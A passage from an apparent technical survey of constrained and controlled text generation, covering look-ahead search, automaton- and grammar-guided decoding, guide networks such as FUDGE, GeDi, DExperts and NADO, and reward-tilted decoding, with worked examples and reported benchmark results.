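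The table-to-text results fit that explanation. The task was to turn a table of facts about a restaurant into a sentence or two, using a GPT-2 fine-tuned on only 0.1% of the training data. Plain beam search included 73.6% of the facts. Constrained beam search and grid beam search raised that to 91.6% and 94.1%, but scored slightly lower than plain beam search on BLEU, which measures similarity to human-written texts by counting shared word sequences. NeuroLogic covered 97.6% of the facts with a BLEU score of 47.6, and greedy look-ahead covered 100% with a BLEU score of 49.2. When the model was fine-tuned on 5% of the training data, look-ahead's BLEU advantage over NeuroLogic shrank from 1.6 points to 0.5. A base model that has learned the task already tends to leave room for the required content, which suggests that look-ahead would add less with a strong current model, though Lu and colleagues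 had no such model to test.

### Constraints on order

Tu, Yavuz and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Anticipatory Text Generation*, object that NeuroLogic A\*esque applies only to constraints on words. They are right about this algorithm, because its heuristic needs a phrase whose probability it can read from the softmax. Even the grammatical rules in the question task amount to lists of words for the first few positions. The objection applies to search in general only if nothing else can replace that heuristic.

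A finite automaton can do so when the constraint concerns order or timing, such as "mention the dog before the frisbee". *TRIDENT* (Collura, Tit and colleagues, 2025) introduces an automaton-guided beam search (ABS). The user writes the constraint in a temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "next" and "until", and software compiles it into an automaton. A shortest-path algorithm then labels each state with the minimum number of tokens needed to reach an accepting state. In the paper's example, the text must contain "cat" and "politician" before it ends. "Cat" takes one token, "politician" three and the end marker one, so the starting state has a distance of 5. After "politician", the distance is 2.

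The search guarantees a valid output in the same way as Dang and colleagues' mask, by ruling out tokens that leave too little room to finish. It also pushes up the scores of tokens that bring the automaton closer to acceptance. With $d$ for the current distance and $r$ for the number of tokens left, the strength of the push is

$$\alpha = \alpha_{\min} + (1 - \alpha_{\min}) \cdot \min\left(1, \left(\frac{d}{r}\right)^{\gamma}\right)$$

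and the token's log-probability moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way up to that of the most probable token. Take a limit of 32 tokens, $\alpha_{\min} = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$. If the most probable token has log-probability −1 and "cat" has −6, the search scores "cat" at about −3.1 at the start. If neither word has appeared with ten tokens left, $\alpha$ is 0.75 and "cat" scores −2.25. With five tokens left there is no slack, so $\alpha$ is 1 and "cat" draws level with the top token. Once the search is over, the algorithm ranks the texts in the beam by their ordinary probability, without the push.

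This method looks ahead in the automaton but not in the text. It computes how many tokens away "snow" is, but not how likely the model is to write it. In the summer and winter example, all four openings are the same distance from acceptance, so a beam of two keeps the summer ones and finishes with the story of probability 0.015. Collura and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sound but not optimal, and warn that the automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

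They tested it on a version of CommonGen in which the concepts must appear in a given order. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 64 beams met the constraint every time. With only a prompt, GPT-4o met it 73.9% of the time, GPT-4 83.3% and the reasoning model o1 99.8%. The guarantee was therefore a large advantage over ordinary chat models of 2024, but almost none over o1, released the same year. The Llama sentences were the best of the five systems on two automatic quality measures and the worst on another.

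The method also works beyond text. Collura and colleagues used it with an image classifier that labels sequences of clothes, under rules such as never wearing sneakers and sandals in the same outfit. It raised the share of sequences labelled entirely correctly from 64.1% to 80.7%.

### Rules and goals

Some conditions depend on what the text describes. In Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle, the model must write a series of actions for a robot hand to rearrange stacks of coloured blocks into a target layout. A correctly formatted plan can still tell the hand to pick up a block when it is already holding one. A plan can also obey every rule but make no progress towards the target, for example by picking up a block and putting it back down.

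Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo (2026), in *SEM-CTRL*, treat the two failures separately. They write the rules of the puzzle as an answer set grammar, which is an ordinary grammar with logical conditions attached to its rules. A solver uses it to mask every token that would lead to an illegal action. They search for the goal with Monte Carlo tree search, because putting the goal into the grammar as well would have required a new grammar for every puzzle.

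The tree holds partial outputs, with one more token at each level, and the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It walks down from the root, at each node $s$ choosing the token $a$ that maximises the sum below.
2. At the end of the known part of the tree, it adds the legal next tokens, of which there were between 1 and 15 in these experiments.
3. The base model completes the output from there, usually greedily, with the mask still on.
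4. A program scores the finished output, and the algorithm updates the average score of every node along the path.

$$Q(s,a) + \beta(s) \cdot q(a \mid s) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average score of the outputs that went through token $a$, $q$ is the base model's masked probability for that token, and $N$ counts visits. The second term is large for a token that has a high $q$ but few visits, and it shrinks with every visit. The parameter $\beta$ sets the balance between this term and $Q$.

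The search looks ahead to the end of the output, so the scorer can be any program that judges a finished text. For Blocksworld, a solved puzzle scores 1, and anything else scores the negative of the blocks' estimated distance from the goal, with a penalty for long plans. The tree also keeps its old branches, so the search can return to a first action that looked bad early on, whereas beam search can't return to an action it has dropped.

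Albinhassan and colleagues measured the effects of the mask and the search separately on 50 puzzles. Their best-of-N baseline samples N complete plans and returns the highest-scoring one, with N matched to the number of plans the tree search was allowed to sample.

| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no mask | 0% | 30% |
| Greedy, rules masked | 6% | 40% |
| Tree search, no mask | 12% | 46% |
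| Best of N, no mask | 6% | 66% |
| Best of N, rules masked | 56% | 90% |
| Tree search, rules masked | 76% | 98% |

Most of the improvement comes from combining the mask with a scorer that picks among many complete plans. Tree search itself adds 20 points for the small model and 8 points, or only four puzzles, for the large one. Without the mask, tree search did worse than simple resampling for the large model.

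On the full set of 600 puzzles, the small model solved 74.0% and the large one 96.8%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 98.5% and DeepSeek-R1 solved 96.5%, neither significantly different from the large model. The comparison favours the search, which had the rules in machine-readable form and a distance estimate from a classical planning program, while the reasoning models had only a prompt. The results still show that search can enforce constraints very different from word lists. With the same method, both Llama models also solved every Sudoku and graph-colouring problem in the test sets, though the boards were at most 4 by 4 and the graphs had at most five nodes.

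However, someone has to write the grammar and the scoring program, and both work only for tasks with a definite right answer. Albinhassan and colleagues note that their yes-or-no definition of validity rules out uses such as summarisation.

Tree search suits code because software can check it. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes Planning-Guided Transformer Decoding, which uses look-ahead search to guide a model toward more effective programs. *TreeCoder* (2025) combines hard constraints with soft preferences in a search over partial programs. When a chosen token fails a check, its best-first search goes back to the start of the last line and continues from another branch.

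*TreeCoder* can also apply several grammars at once, which makes simple grammars more expressive. For strings of a's, then b's, then c's, one context-free grammar can require as many a's as b's and another as many b's as c's. Together they require equal numbers of all three, which no single context-free grammar can do. A partial output can pass each grammar's check even when no single ending satisfies both, so backtracking is useful here.

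### Models that can fill in gaps

All of these methods use a base model that writes from left to right. Diffusion language models start from a row of blanks and can fill them in any order, so a partial output may have gaps in the middle, and a parser can't easily tell whether that output can still become valid. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) handles the gaps by sampling from the model's own predictions. When the model proposes a token, the algorithm fills the blanks before it several times and checks the results against a context-free grammar before accepting the token.

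*Large Language Model Meets Constraint Propagation* (2025) treats the text as a constraint-programming problem, in which a solver repeatedly rules out choices that can't be part of any solution. A left-to-right model doesn't directly predict words several positions ahead, so the method supplements it with a masked language model such as BERT, which predicts missing words from the text on both sides.

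### Conditions described in plain language

No grammar defines politeness or factual accuracy. Tu and colleagues therefore describe the condition in a sentence and ask a language model how well the partial text fits it. For required words, the sentence might be "This will be a sentence with these concepts: run team field drill". The score is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to this description $C$ when it comes right after the partial text:

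$$R(x_{\le t}, C) = \frac{\log p(C \mid x_{\le t})}{|C|}$$

The search adds $\lambda R$ to the log-probability of each partial text and keeps the $k$ candidates with the highest totals. To save time, it computes $R$ only for the $2k$ most probable candidates and, in the keyword task, for tokens from the keywords. Because the search generates no continuations, any anticipation has to come from the scoring model, which may have learned, for example, that texts about winter fit a description that mentions snow. $R$ is also not a future-satisfaction probability, since how naturally a description follows a text can depend on much besides whether the finished text will match it.

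Tu and colleagues tested these scores by having models rank pairs of texts, only one of which met a keyword constraint. Accuracy was high for complete sentences but fell sharply for unfinished ones that differed only in their last word. Many models got little more than 60% of those pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a weakness because the search has to work with unfinished sentences at every step.

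The weak signal still improved coverage on CommonGen, where the prompt already asked for the concepts. Coverage rose from 87.5% with beam search to 93.3% for Falcon-7B-Instruct, and from 89.4% to 97.6% for the 40-billion-parameter version. Tu and colleagues also reimplemented NeuroLogic A\*esque for Falcon-7B-Instruct, and their method reached similar coverage much faster.

The same formula reduced toxicity, using the description "This will be a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment." An automatic toxicity scorer rated the worst continuations of Falcon-7B-Instruct at 0.287 on average, down from 0.371, though the texts also became somewhat more repetitive. For factual questions, the description was the retrieved documents. On questions whose documents contained the answer, the share of reference claims that the answers supported rose from 22.2% to 26.3% for Vicuna-13B and from 49.2%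 to 50.3% for LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. When Tu and colleagues instead used the reference claims as the description, which reveal what the answer should contain, Vicuna rose to 41.5% but LLaMA-2 fell to 48.5%, although a reliable estimate of future satisfaction should have helped both.

A classifier trained for the desired quality can score continuations in place of a general language model. *BEAMR* (Landsman, Chen and Zaidi, 2022) uses beam search to propose several short continuations, adds a ready-made classifier's score to each one's log-probability, and samples one at random, favoring higher totals. It appends that continuation to the text and repeats. The short continuation is itself the look-ahead. Because the classifier reads ordinary text, it doesn't need to share the base model's vocabulary. This brings search closer to trained guides, but the classifier doesn't need to be trained on partial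 outputs or on this particular base model.

When Landsman and colleagues steered GPT-2-large toward positive text, 95.3% of its continuations of neutral prompts were positive, compared with 50.0% without steering. Search was less effective when they asked for negative continuations of positive prompts, because it can only choose among continuations that the base model proposes, and 72.9% were still positive. Replacing GPT-2 with a version fine-tuned toward negative text reduced this to 28.4%, but that requires changing the base model.

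## Guide networks trained to predict whether a constraint will be met

BEAMR's classifier can score a candidate only after the base model has generated several words past it. A guide can score one without this continuation because engineers train it on unfinished texts.

### A classifier for unfinished text

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a small neural network to predict from the beginning of a text whether the whole text will have a given attribute, such as formality. The training data come from complete texts labeled as having the attribute or not. Yang and Klein cut each text off at every position and give each fragment the label of the whole text.

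In the snow example, 5% of the fragments ending in "summer" and 50% of those ending in "winter" are labelled positive. The network minimises its training loss by predicting 0.05 and 0.5, which are the two future-satisfaction probabilities. Averaging over labels replaces the sum over continuations, which is impossible to compute.

During generation, the guide estimates the probability that the constraint will be met after adding each of the base model's 200 most probable next tokens. The program multiplies each estimate by the base model's probability for that token, then rescales the products to sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule with an estimate in place of the exact probability that the constraint will be met.

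Yang and Klein tested this on poetry by having GPT-2-medium complete couplets. The second line had to be in iambic pentameter, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. They trained a separate guide for each condition and added the three guides' log-probabilities to the base model's. In one case the line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables the model could have written "clear", but it wrote "pretty" first, so "clear" landed on the tenth. With the guides, 44% of 154 completions of lines from Shakespeare's sonnets met all three conditions, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for GPT-2 alone. Only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines passed, because the checker rejects archaic pronunciations and loose rhymes.

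Adding the log-probabilities treats the conditions as independent given the text so far. That is roughly true of metre and rhyme, but would not be for the words "snow" and "camel".

### Comparing two language models

FUDGE has to run its classifier once per candidate, which is why it looks at only 200 tokens. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, found a way to score the whole vocabulary at once. They fine-tune a small language model on labelled texts, each preceded by a code such as "positive" or "negative". The model then gives two next-token distributions, one for each code, and Bayes' rule converts them into the probability that the text belongs to the wanted class $c$ rather than the opposite class $\bar{c}$:

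$$P(c \mid x_{\le t}) = \frac{P(c)\,P(x_{\le t} \mid c)}{P(c)\,P(x_{\le t} \mid c) + P(\bar{c})\,P(x_{\le t} \mid \bar{c})}$$

Two runs of the guide are enough, because each returns a probability for every token. *Air-Decoding* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with the opening "The painting". The positive distribution gives "good" a probability of 0.1 and "of" 0.03, while the negative one gives them 0.01 and 0.05. With equal priors, the probability of the positive class is 0.1/0.11, or 0.91, after "good" and 0.03/0.08, or 0.375, after "of".

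The comparison also cancels out whatever the two classes share. A guide fine-tuned on film reviews makes words like "cinematic" likely under both codes, so the ratio hardly favours them. Krause and colleagues found that such a model, when sampled directly, tended to turn the openings of book chapters into film reviews. GPT-2-XL guided by the same model produced text that still read like a book and had the requested tone.

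If the two distributions were exact, this formula would give the chance that the finished text belongs to the class, which is also what FUDGE estimates. Krause and colleagues depart from the exact rule to get stronger control, dividing the log-probabilities by the length of the text, raising the class probability to a power $\omega$ greater than 1, and discarding many of the tokens with a low class probability.

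Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, drop the classification step altogether. They fine-tune one model, the expert, on text with the wanted quality and another, the anti-expert, on text with the opposite quality. The next-token rule is

$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left( \frac{P^{+}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{P^{-}(x_t \mid x_{<t})} \right)^{a}$$

where $P^{+}$ is the expert, $P^{-}$ is the anti-expert and $a$ sets the strength. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is the factor by which the new token changes the odds that the text belongs to the wanted class. The exact target uses the change in probability instead, and the two differ most when success is already likely. If a token raises the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.99, the exact rule multiplies its probability by 1.1. The odds rise from 9 to 99, so DExperts with $a = 1$ multiplies it by 11. It therefore keeps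 pushing hard on a text that hardly needs it.

The method still removed much of GPT-2-large's toxicity. Liu and colleagues sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts and used an automatic scorer to flag toxic ones. At least one continuation was toxic for 52.0% of prompts without control, 21.7% with GeDi and 12.8% with DExperts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so it rises as fluency falls. It was 25 without control, 60 with GeDi and 32 with DExperts. An expert and anti-expert trained on only about 650 comments each were enough to reduce toxicity to GeDi's level. The experts could also steer a GPT-3 model through an interface that returned only the 100 most probable tokens.

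Later comparisons have given conflicting results on how well these two methods control sentiment. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, reran 12 systems on the same prompts and scored them with three classifiers. Most systems did worse than their developers had reported. GeDi produced the requested sentiment 91.2% of the time, about as often as Llama 2 70B did when simply asked for it (90.7%), but DExperts did so only 50.4% of the time. A system would score about the same by chance, or by steering every text toward the same sentiment. Zhong and colleagues had measured 94.7% for DExperts, so a fault in the rerun seems more likely than a failure of the method.

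### NADO: learning the base model's own success rate

NADO, short for NeurAlly-Decomposed Oracle, returns to the exact target. The "oracle" is any program that takes a finished text and answers yes or no. Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, define a success-rate function

$$R(x_{\le t}) = \Pr\left[\text{the base model's finished text meets } \alpha \mid x_{\le t}\right]$$

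which is the future-satisfaction probability. For a finished text, $R$ is 1 or 0. Before the first token, it equals $Z$, the chance that an unguided output succeeds.

Their target is again the base model conditioned on $\alpha$, the closest distribution to the base model that never violates the constraint. In terms of $R$, its next-token rule is

$$p^{*}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \frac{R(x_{\le t})}{R(x_{<t})}$$

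When these probabilities are multiplied along a whole text, each intermediate value of $R$ appears once above the line and once below it, so it cancels. What remains is $p(x)/Z$ for a valid text and zero for an invalid one. (Meng and colleagues write the closeness condition as $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, which is infinite for any $q$ that rules out something the base model can write. The formula is the minimiser of $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$.)

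$R$ can't be computed exactly, so a network $\hat{R}$ learns to approximate it. The training data are complete outputs sampled from the base model. The checker runs on each output, and its result becomes the label for every prefix of that output. The network minimises the cross-entropy between its estimates and these labels, which on average is equivalent to minimising it against the true $R$. Training doesn't need any text written or labelled by people, unless the checker is itself a classifier trained on such data. A single run of the network gives an estimate for every possible next token.

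### Making the estimates agree with each other

The true success rates satisfy a consistency condition. The rate before a token must equal the average of the rates after it, weighted by the base model's probabilities:

$$R(x_{<t}) = \sum_{x_t} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\, R(x_{\le t})$$

In the snow example, $0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.23$, which is the overall chance of snow. A trained network can break this rule, for instance by estimating 0.05 and 0.5 correctly but giving 0.3 instead of 0.23 for the step before. Meng and colleagues therefore add a regulariser to the training loss that treats each side of the equation as a yes-or-no probability and penalises the KL divergence between them. They tune the regulariser's weight for each task.

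In the keyword experiments, the penalty mainly preserved the quality of the text. Without it, the guided model kept including the required words as training went on, but its sentences got worse.

Consistency alone doesn't make a guide accurate. A network that outputs 0.5 for every partial text is perfectly consistent, but it provides no control because it multiplies every token's probability by the same number. The guide has to learn which texts succeed from the cross-entropy loss.

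### When the samples contain too few successes

If the base model meets the constraint once in 1,000 outputs and the engineers draw 32 samples for each input, about 97% of inputs will have no successful sample to learn from. Meng and colleagues address this with importance sampling. They use a partly trained guide to steer the base model and draw training samples from the resulting distribution $\hat{q}$. They then multiply each sample's loss by $p(x)/\hat{q}(x)$ to keep the expected loss unchanged.

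If the rough guide raises the success rate from 0.001 to 0.25, an average batch of 32 contains eight successes. Each success has a weight of around 0.001/0.25, or 1/250, and each failure has a weight of around 0.999/0.75, or 1.3. The network trains on many more successes but still learns how rare they are for the base model. The rough guide is trained in a warm-up stage to make known valid texts more probable. Training becomes harder as the number of constraints grows, since even a rough guide may then produce few successes.

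In translation, the base model often produces the same sentence in all eight samples. The samples are therefore drawn at a higher temperature, which flattens the token probabilities, and are again reweighted to correct for the higher temperature.

### Asking for a proportion

Meng and colleagues also derive a version for soft constraints, in which only a chosen share $r$ of outputs should satisfy the checker. The odds between any two successful texts stay as they were, and so do the odds between any two failures. Only the totals of the two groups change. Each token's probability becomes proportional to

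$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left[ u\,R(x_{\le t}) + v\,(1 - R(x_{\le t})) \right], \qquad u = \frac{r}{Z}, \quad v = \frac{1-r}{1-Z}$$

If 80% of stories should mention snow, then $u$ is 0.8/0.23, or 3.48, and $v$ is 0.2/0.77, or 0.26. The bracket is 0.42 for "summer" and 1.87 for "winter", so the probability of "winter" is 0.75, between the base model's 0.40 and the strict constraint's 0.87. With $r = 1$ the formula reduces to the strict one, which is the only case they tested. Rewards that grade texts on a scale need a different kind of guide.

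### How errors grow with length

A real guide's estimates are wrong by some amount. Suppose they are never off by more than a factor $\delta$, so that $\hat{R}$ lies between $R/\delta$ and $\delta R$ for every partial text. For outputs of $L$ tokens, Meng and colleagues prove that the guided distribution $q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^{*} \,\|\, q) < (2L + 2) \ln \delta$$

If the guide also meets the consistency condition exactly, the bound no longer depends on length:

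$$\mathrm{KL}(p^{*} \,\|\, q) < 2 \ln \delta$$

With $\delta = 1.1$ and $L = 32$, the general bound is $66 \times 0.0953$, or about 6.3 nats (the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms). The consistent bound is $2 \times 0.0953$, or about 0.19 nats.

The difference comes from rescaling. An inconsistent guide's products don't sum to one, so the program has to rescale them at every step. The rescaling factor can be as large as $\delta^2$ or as small as $1/\delta^2$, because it depends on the errors in both the current and previous estimates. Over $L$ steps this adds up to $2L \ln \delta$, and the first and last estimates contribute another $2 \ln \delta$. A consistent guide needs no rescaling because its products already sum to one. Its estimates therefore cancel along the text as the true ones do, which leaves only the errors in the first and last estimates.

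With a bound of 6.3 nats, the target's outputs could be, as a geometric average, about 540 times less probable under the guided model than under the target. With 0.19 nats, the factor is 1.21. At 320 tokens, the general bound grows to 61 nats, which is too large to be useful, while the consistent bound is still 0.19.

An inconsistent guide can underrate the best next token by 10% and overrate the alternatives by 10% at every step, and the effects compound. If a consistent guide made the same errors, its estimates along the best path would fall further below the truth with each token and soon be off by more than 10%. So keeping a consistent guide within the error limit everywhere also prevents its errors from building up.

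Both results are upper bounds, and the actual divergence can be far lower. For example, if a guide's estimates are 10% too high for every candidate at a step, the rescaling removes the error completely. The assumption behind the bounds also requires the guide to output exactly zero where $R$ is zero because success is impossible, which a network with an ordinary probability output cannot do. The regulariser only encourages consistency, so the tighter bound isn't strictly guaranteed for a trained guide. The bounds give a reason to use the regulariser for long outputs, but they don't predict how well a particular guide will perform.

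### FUDGE and NADO on formal translation

Yang and Klein tested their guide on translating transcribed Spanish conversations into formal English, as did Meng and colleagues. The base model was MarianMT, a ready-made translation system. BLEU compares the output with formal English translations written by people, and a separate classifier scores formality from 0 to 1.

| Method | BLEU | Formality |
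|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.98 | 0.45 |
| Base model, then a rewriting model | 7.87 | 0.96 |
| FUDGE | 17.96 | 0.51 |
| NADO | 20.84 | 0.54 |
| NADO, samples drawn at temperature 1.25 | 21.04 | 0.53 |

The rewriting model in the second row made nearly everything formal but lost much of the meaning, which shows that formality on its own is easy to achieve. NADO's BLEU score was almost three points higher than FUDGE's, and its formality score was slightly higher.

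Meng and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in training data. FUDGE's formality guide learned from English sentences that people had written about entertainment and music, while the base model's probabilities describe its own translations. Bayes' rule applies only if both factors refer to the same distribution. NADO's guide learned from 80,000 of the base model's translations, eight for each of 10,000 Spanish sentences, with labels from a formality classifier.

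The snow example shows how a mismatch does harm. Suppose a guide learns from the diaries of Alpine hikers, half of whom mention snow, even in summer. It then estimates a 0.5 probability of snow after both "summer" and "winter", so the base model still picks "summer" 60% of the time, even though 19 in 20 of its summer stories contain no snow.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other differences between the two methods. FUDGE's classifier takes only the English text as input, on the assumption that formality doesn't depend on the Spanish sentence. NADO's guide shares the translation model's encoder, so it also uses the Spanish sentence. It is also a different kind of network and is trained with the regulariser. Any of these differences could account for part of the gain in BLEU. A fair test of the mismatch would train the same network on both kinds of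 data.

The mismatch is also not inherent to FUDGE. For the poetry task, Yang and Klein trained their guides on ten million samples from GPT-2-medium, the model they were controlling. If a program labels such samples, a FUDGE classifier trained on them estimates the same quantity as NADO.

### No guarantee

Yang and Klein state that FUDGE can't fully guarantee its outputs, and Dang and colleagues say the same of GeDi and NADO. Small errors in the guide's estimates can cause large failures when the base model strongly prefers a wrong token. Suppose a story must include "snow" but has one word left and still lacks it, and the base model gives "snow" a probability of 0.01. The guide estimates the chance of meeting the constraint as 0.98 if the last word is "snow" and 0.02 if it is any other word, so each estimate is off by only 0.02. Multiplying these estimates by the base model's probabilities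 gives 0.0098 for "snow" and 0.0198 for all other words combined, so the story fails about two times in three.

A mask would prevent this failure, because a program can determine that only "snow" meets the constraint. No such program exists for formality, since no single word makes success certain or impossible. FUDGE can also fail because it considers only the 200 top-ranked candidates, so it can't choose a required word that ranks lower.

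### Learning the checker's mistakes

A guide learns to steer text toward what the checker accepts, even when the checker is wrong. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their formality classifier may rely on superficial features, such as "uh" and "gonna", and that NADO tends to fix those. In one of their examples, the base model translated a phrase as "where there's trouble." and NADO capitalized the W. Yang and Klein also report that FUDGE often just corrects punctuation and capitalization. An average formality score of 0.54 may therefore overstate how much the style changed.

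The same problem can cause harm when a guide is trained to reduce toxicity. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that toxicity classifiers overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities or that members of racial minorities wrote. A guide trained on labels from such a classifier would learn to steer away from this text, and the classifier would score the change as an improvement. For this reason, Liu and colleagues also had people rate the outputs.

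### Loss of fluency under strong control

GeDi and DExperts both have a strength setting, which raises the guide's estimates to a power. Users may want to increase it when the guide is weak. If the constraint is strict and the guide is exact, the correct power is 1, because every output already meets the constraint at that power and a higher one only distorts the text. Squaring the guide's estimates in the snow example cuts the share of stories that open with "summer" from 13% to 1.5%. Yang and Klein leave the power at 1 for this reason, although they note that raising it would be easy.

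Zhong and colleagues found that fluency falls rapidly once the strength passes a critical value, a failure they call attribute collapse. In their example, the guide's estimates for "good" and "of" after "The painting" are 0.91 and 0.375. At a power of 1, these estimates raise the odds of "good" relative to "of" by a factor of 2.4. At a power of 10, the factor is about 7,000, which can outweigh the much higher probability that the base model gives "of". In one of their samples, GeDi continued a text about a movie with "enchant the senses with its Enchantment of enchanting Art Deco enchanting enchanting".

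Their remedy is to compress the two class-conditional distributions before comparing them, replacing each probability $P$ with $-1/\ln P$. The estimates become 0.67 for "good" and 0.46 for "of", and the factor at a power of 10 falls from 7,000 to about 40. They tested it on sentiment control with GPT-2-medium:

| Method | Requested sentiment | Perplexity | Fluency rated by people (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
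| GeDi | 94.2% | 170 | 2.60 |
| DExperts | 94.7% | 52 | 3.02 |
| Air-Decoding | 96.8% | 27 | 3.96 |

The compressed values are no longer probabilities, so the method can no longer be said to approximate the exact target. Zhong and colleagues also say they have not investigated the fundamental reason it works.

Whether fluency collapses depends partly on which tokens the guide may choose from. Liu and colleagues found a smooth trade-off between sentiment and fluency across the range of DExperts strengths they tried. They first restricted the choice to the base model's most probable tokens, which together held 90% of the probability. Zhong and colleagues always allowed the top 200 tokens, which at many positions would include words that make no sense. A tighter limit probably protects fluency, but it also rules out some words that the constraint may need.

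### Later guides

In *DiNADO*, the direct successor to NADO, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) split the guide's estimate into an overall scale and the relative strengths of the possible next tokens. In one version, they compute the scale with a formula that makes the consistency condition hold exactly. This version has the tighter error bound in theory, but in practice it did worse than one that kept the regulariser. They found that an overestimate at the start can push later "probabilities" above 1, and that exact consistency made it harder to learn which texts succeed.

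The version with the regulariser did better than NADO on formal translation. With GPT-2-large as the base model, BLEU rose from 20.76 to 21.06 and formality from 0.53 to 0.59. A third version reached 21.58 and 0.60, but it requires fine-tuning the base model. Lu and colleagues also show that NADO's training signal becomes very noisy when the guide is confidently wrong, as can happen when successes are rare. On keyword constraints, they weighted each distinct sample by its probability under the base model and could then use as few as 4 samples per input, where NADO needed 32, with little loss in performance.

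Researchers were still applying FUDGE to newer base models in 2025. *Grammar Control in Dialogue Response Generation for Language Learning Chatbots* (2025) describes guides that make Llama 3 8B use specific grammatical constructions when talking with a learner. Each construction has its own guide, trained on fragments of every length. A hybrid version applies the guides to a fine-tuned Llama. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025) uses FUDGE to control the difficulty of a conversation.

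*TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) raises two objections to such guides. First, a guide that predicts the end of a text from its beginning must implicitly learn what the base model is likely to write next, which is hard to do reliably. Second, each new attribute usually requires another guide, often a large one. The first objection is stronger for a strong base model, because its continuations are harder for a small network to predict.

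*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) avoids training the grammar guides by replacing them with short Python programs that score partial texts. It uses these scores to reweight the particles in sequential Monte Carlo, whereas the FUDGE version follows a single text. Short programs suit grammatical constructions because a programmer can write down what to look for. Qualities such as politeness are much harder to express this way, so they still need a trained model.

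## Guide networks trained on a reward

People can usually tell which of two answers is more polite or more helpful, even though nobody can write a program that checks for it. Engineers use such comparisons to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person preferred. Training minimises

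$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x_w) - r(x_l)\big)$$

where $r(x_w)$ is the score of the preferred answer, $r(x_l)$ is the score of the other one, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. Only differences between scores affect this loss, so no particular score counts as success. A guide therefore has to predict how high the finished answer will score, instead of whether it will pass.

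### The reward-tilted distribution

A reward model makes mistakes, so the text with the highest possible score may be strange or useless. The usual objective therefore favours a high score but penalises drift from the base model $p$. It looks for the distribution $q$ over complete answers that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(q/p)$ under $q$, so the two terms combine into one:

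$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}\right]$$

The values in the denominator don't sum to 1. Dividing them by their sum $Z_r$ gives a proper distribution,

$$p^{*}(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z_r}$$

and the objective becomes $\beta \log Z_r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^{*})$. The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $q = p^{*}$. The best distribution is therefore the base model's own, with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward.

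*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two possible answers to a political question. The base model writes a left-leaning answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1, and the user's reward is 1 for the left-leaning answer and 2 for the neutral one. With $\beta = 1$, multiplying each probability by the exponential of its reward gives $0.9e$ and $0.1e^2$. The neutral answer's probability therefore rises only to 0.23, because the penalty for drift preserves much of the base model's bias.

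A yes-or-no constraint is the special case where the reward is 0 for a valid text and minus infinity for an invalid one. The exponential is then 1 or 0, and $p^{*}$ is the base model conditioned on the constraint. Finite rewards of 1 for a valid text and 0 for an invalid one instead multiply the odds of a valid text by $e^{1/\beta}$. Snow then appears in 45% of the stories at $\beta = 1$ and in 98% at $\beta = 0.2$, up from 23% without control.

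Guide networks have the same goal as fine-tuning on human preferences, but they leave the language model's weights unchanged. PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, fine-tunes those weights to raise the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts them using preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

The exact next-token rule needs the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all continuations, which is as hard to compute as the future-satisfaction probability. Many reward guides use a simpler quantity, the average reward $V$, and exponentiate it afterwards:

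$$q(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; e^{V(x_{\le t})/\beta}$$

The order of averaging and exponentiating matters when control is strong. If a story gets a reward of 1 for mentioning snow and 0 otherwise, and $\beta = 0.1$, the exact rule starts 87% of stories with "winter". The simpler rule weights "summer" by $e^{0.5}$ and "winter" by $e^{5}$, so it starts 98% of stories with "winter" and produces few of the snowy summer stories that the exact target keeps.

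### Controlled Decoding

Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, derive the simpler rule by applying the reward and the KL penalty to each token separately. They train a guide, called a prefix scorer, to estimate $V$ for any unfinished text. Their experiments use small models from Google's PaLM 2 family for both the guide and the base model.

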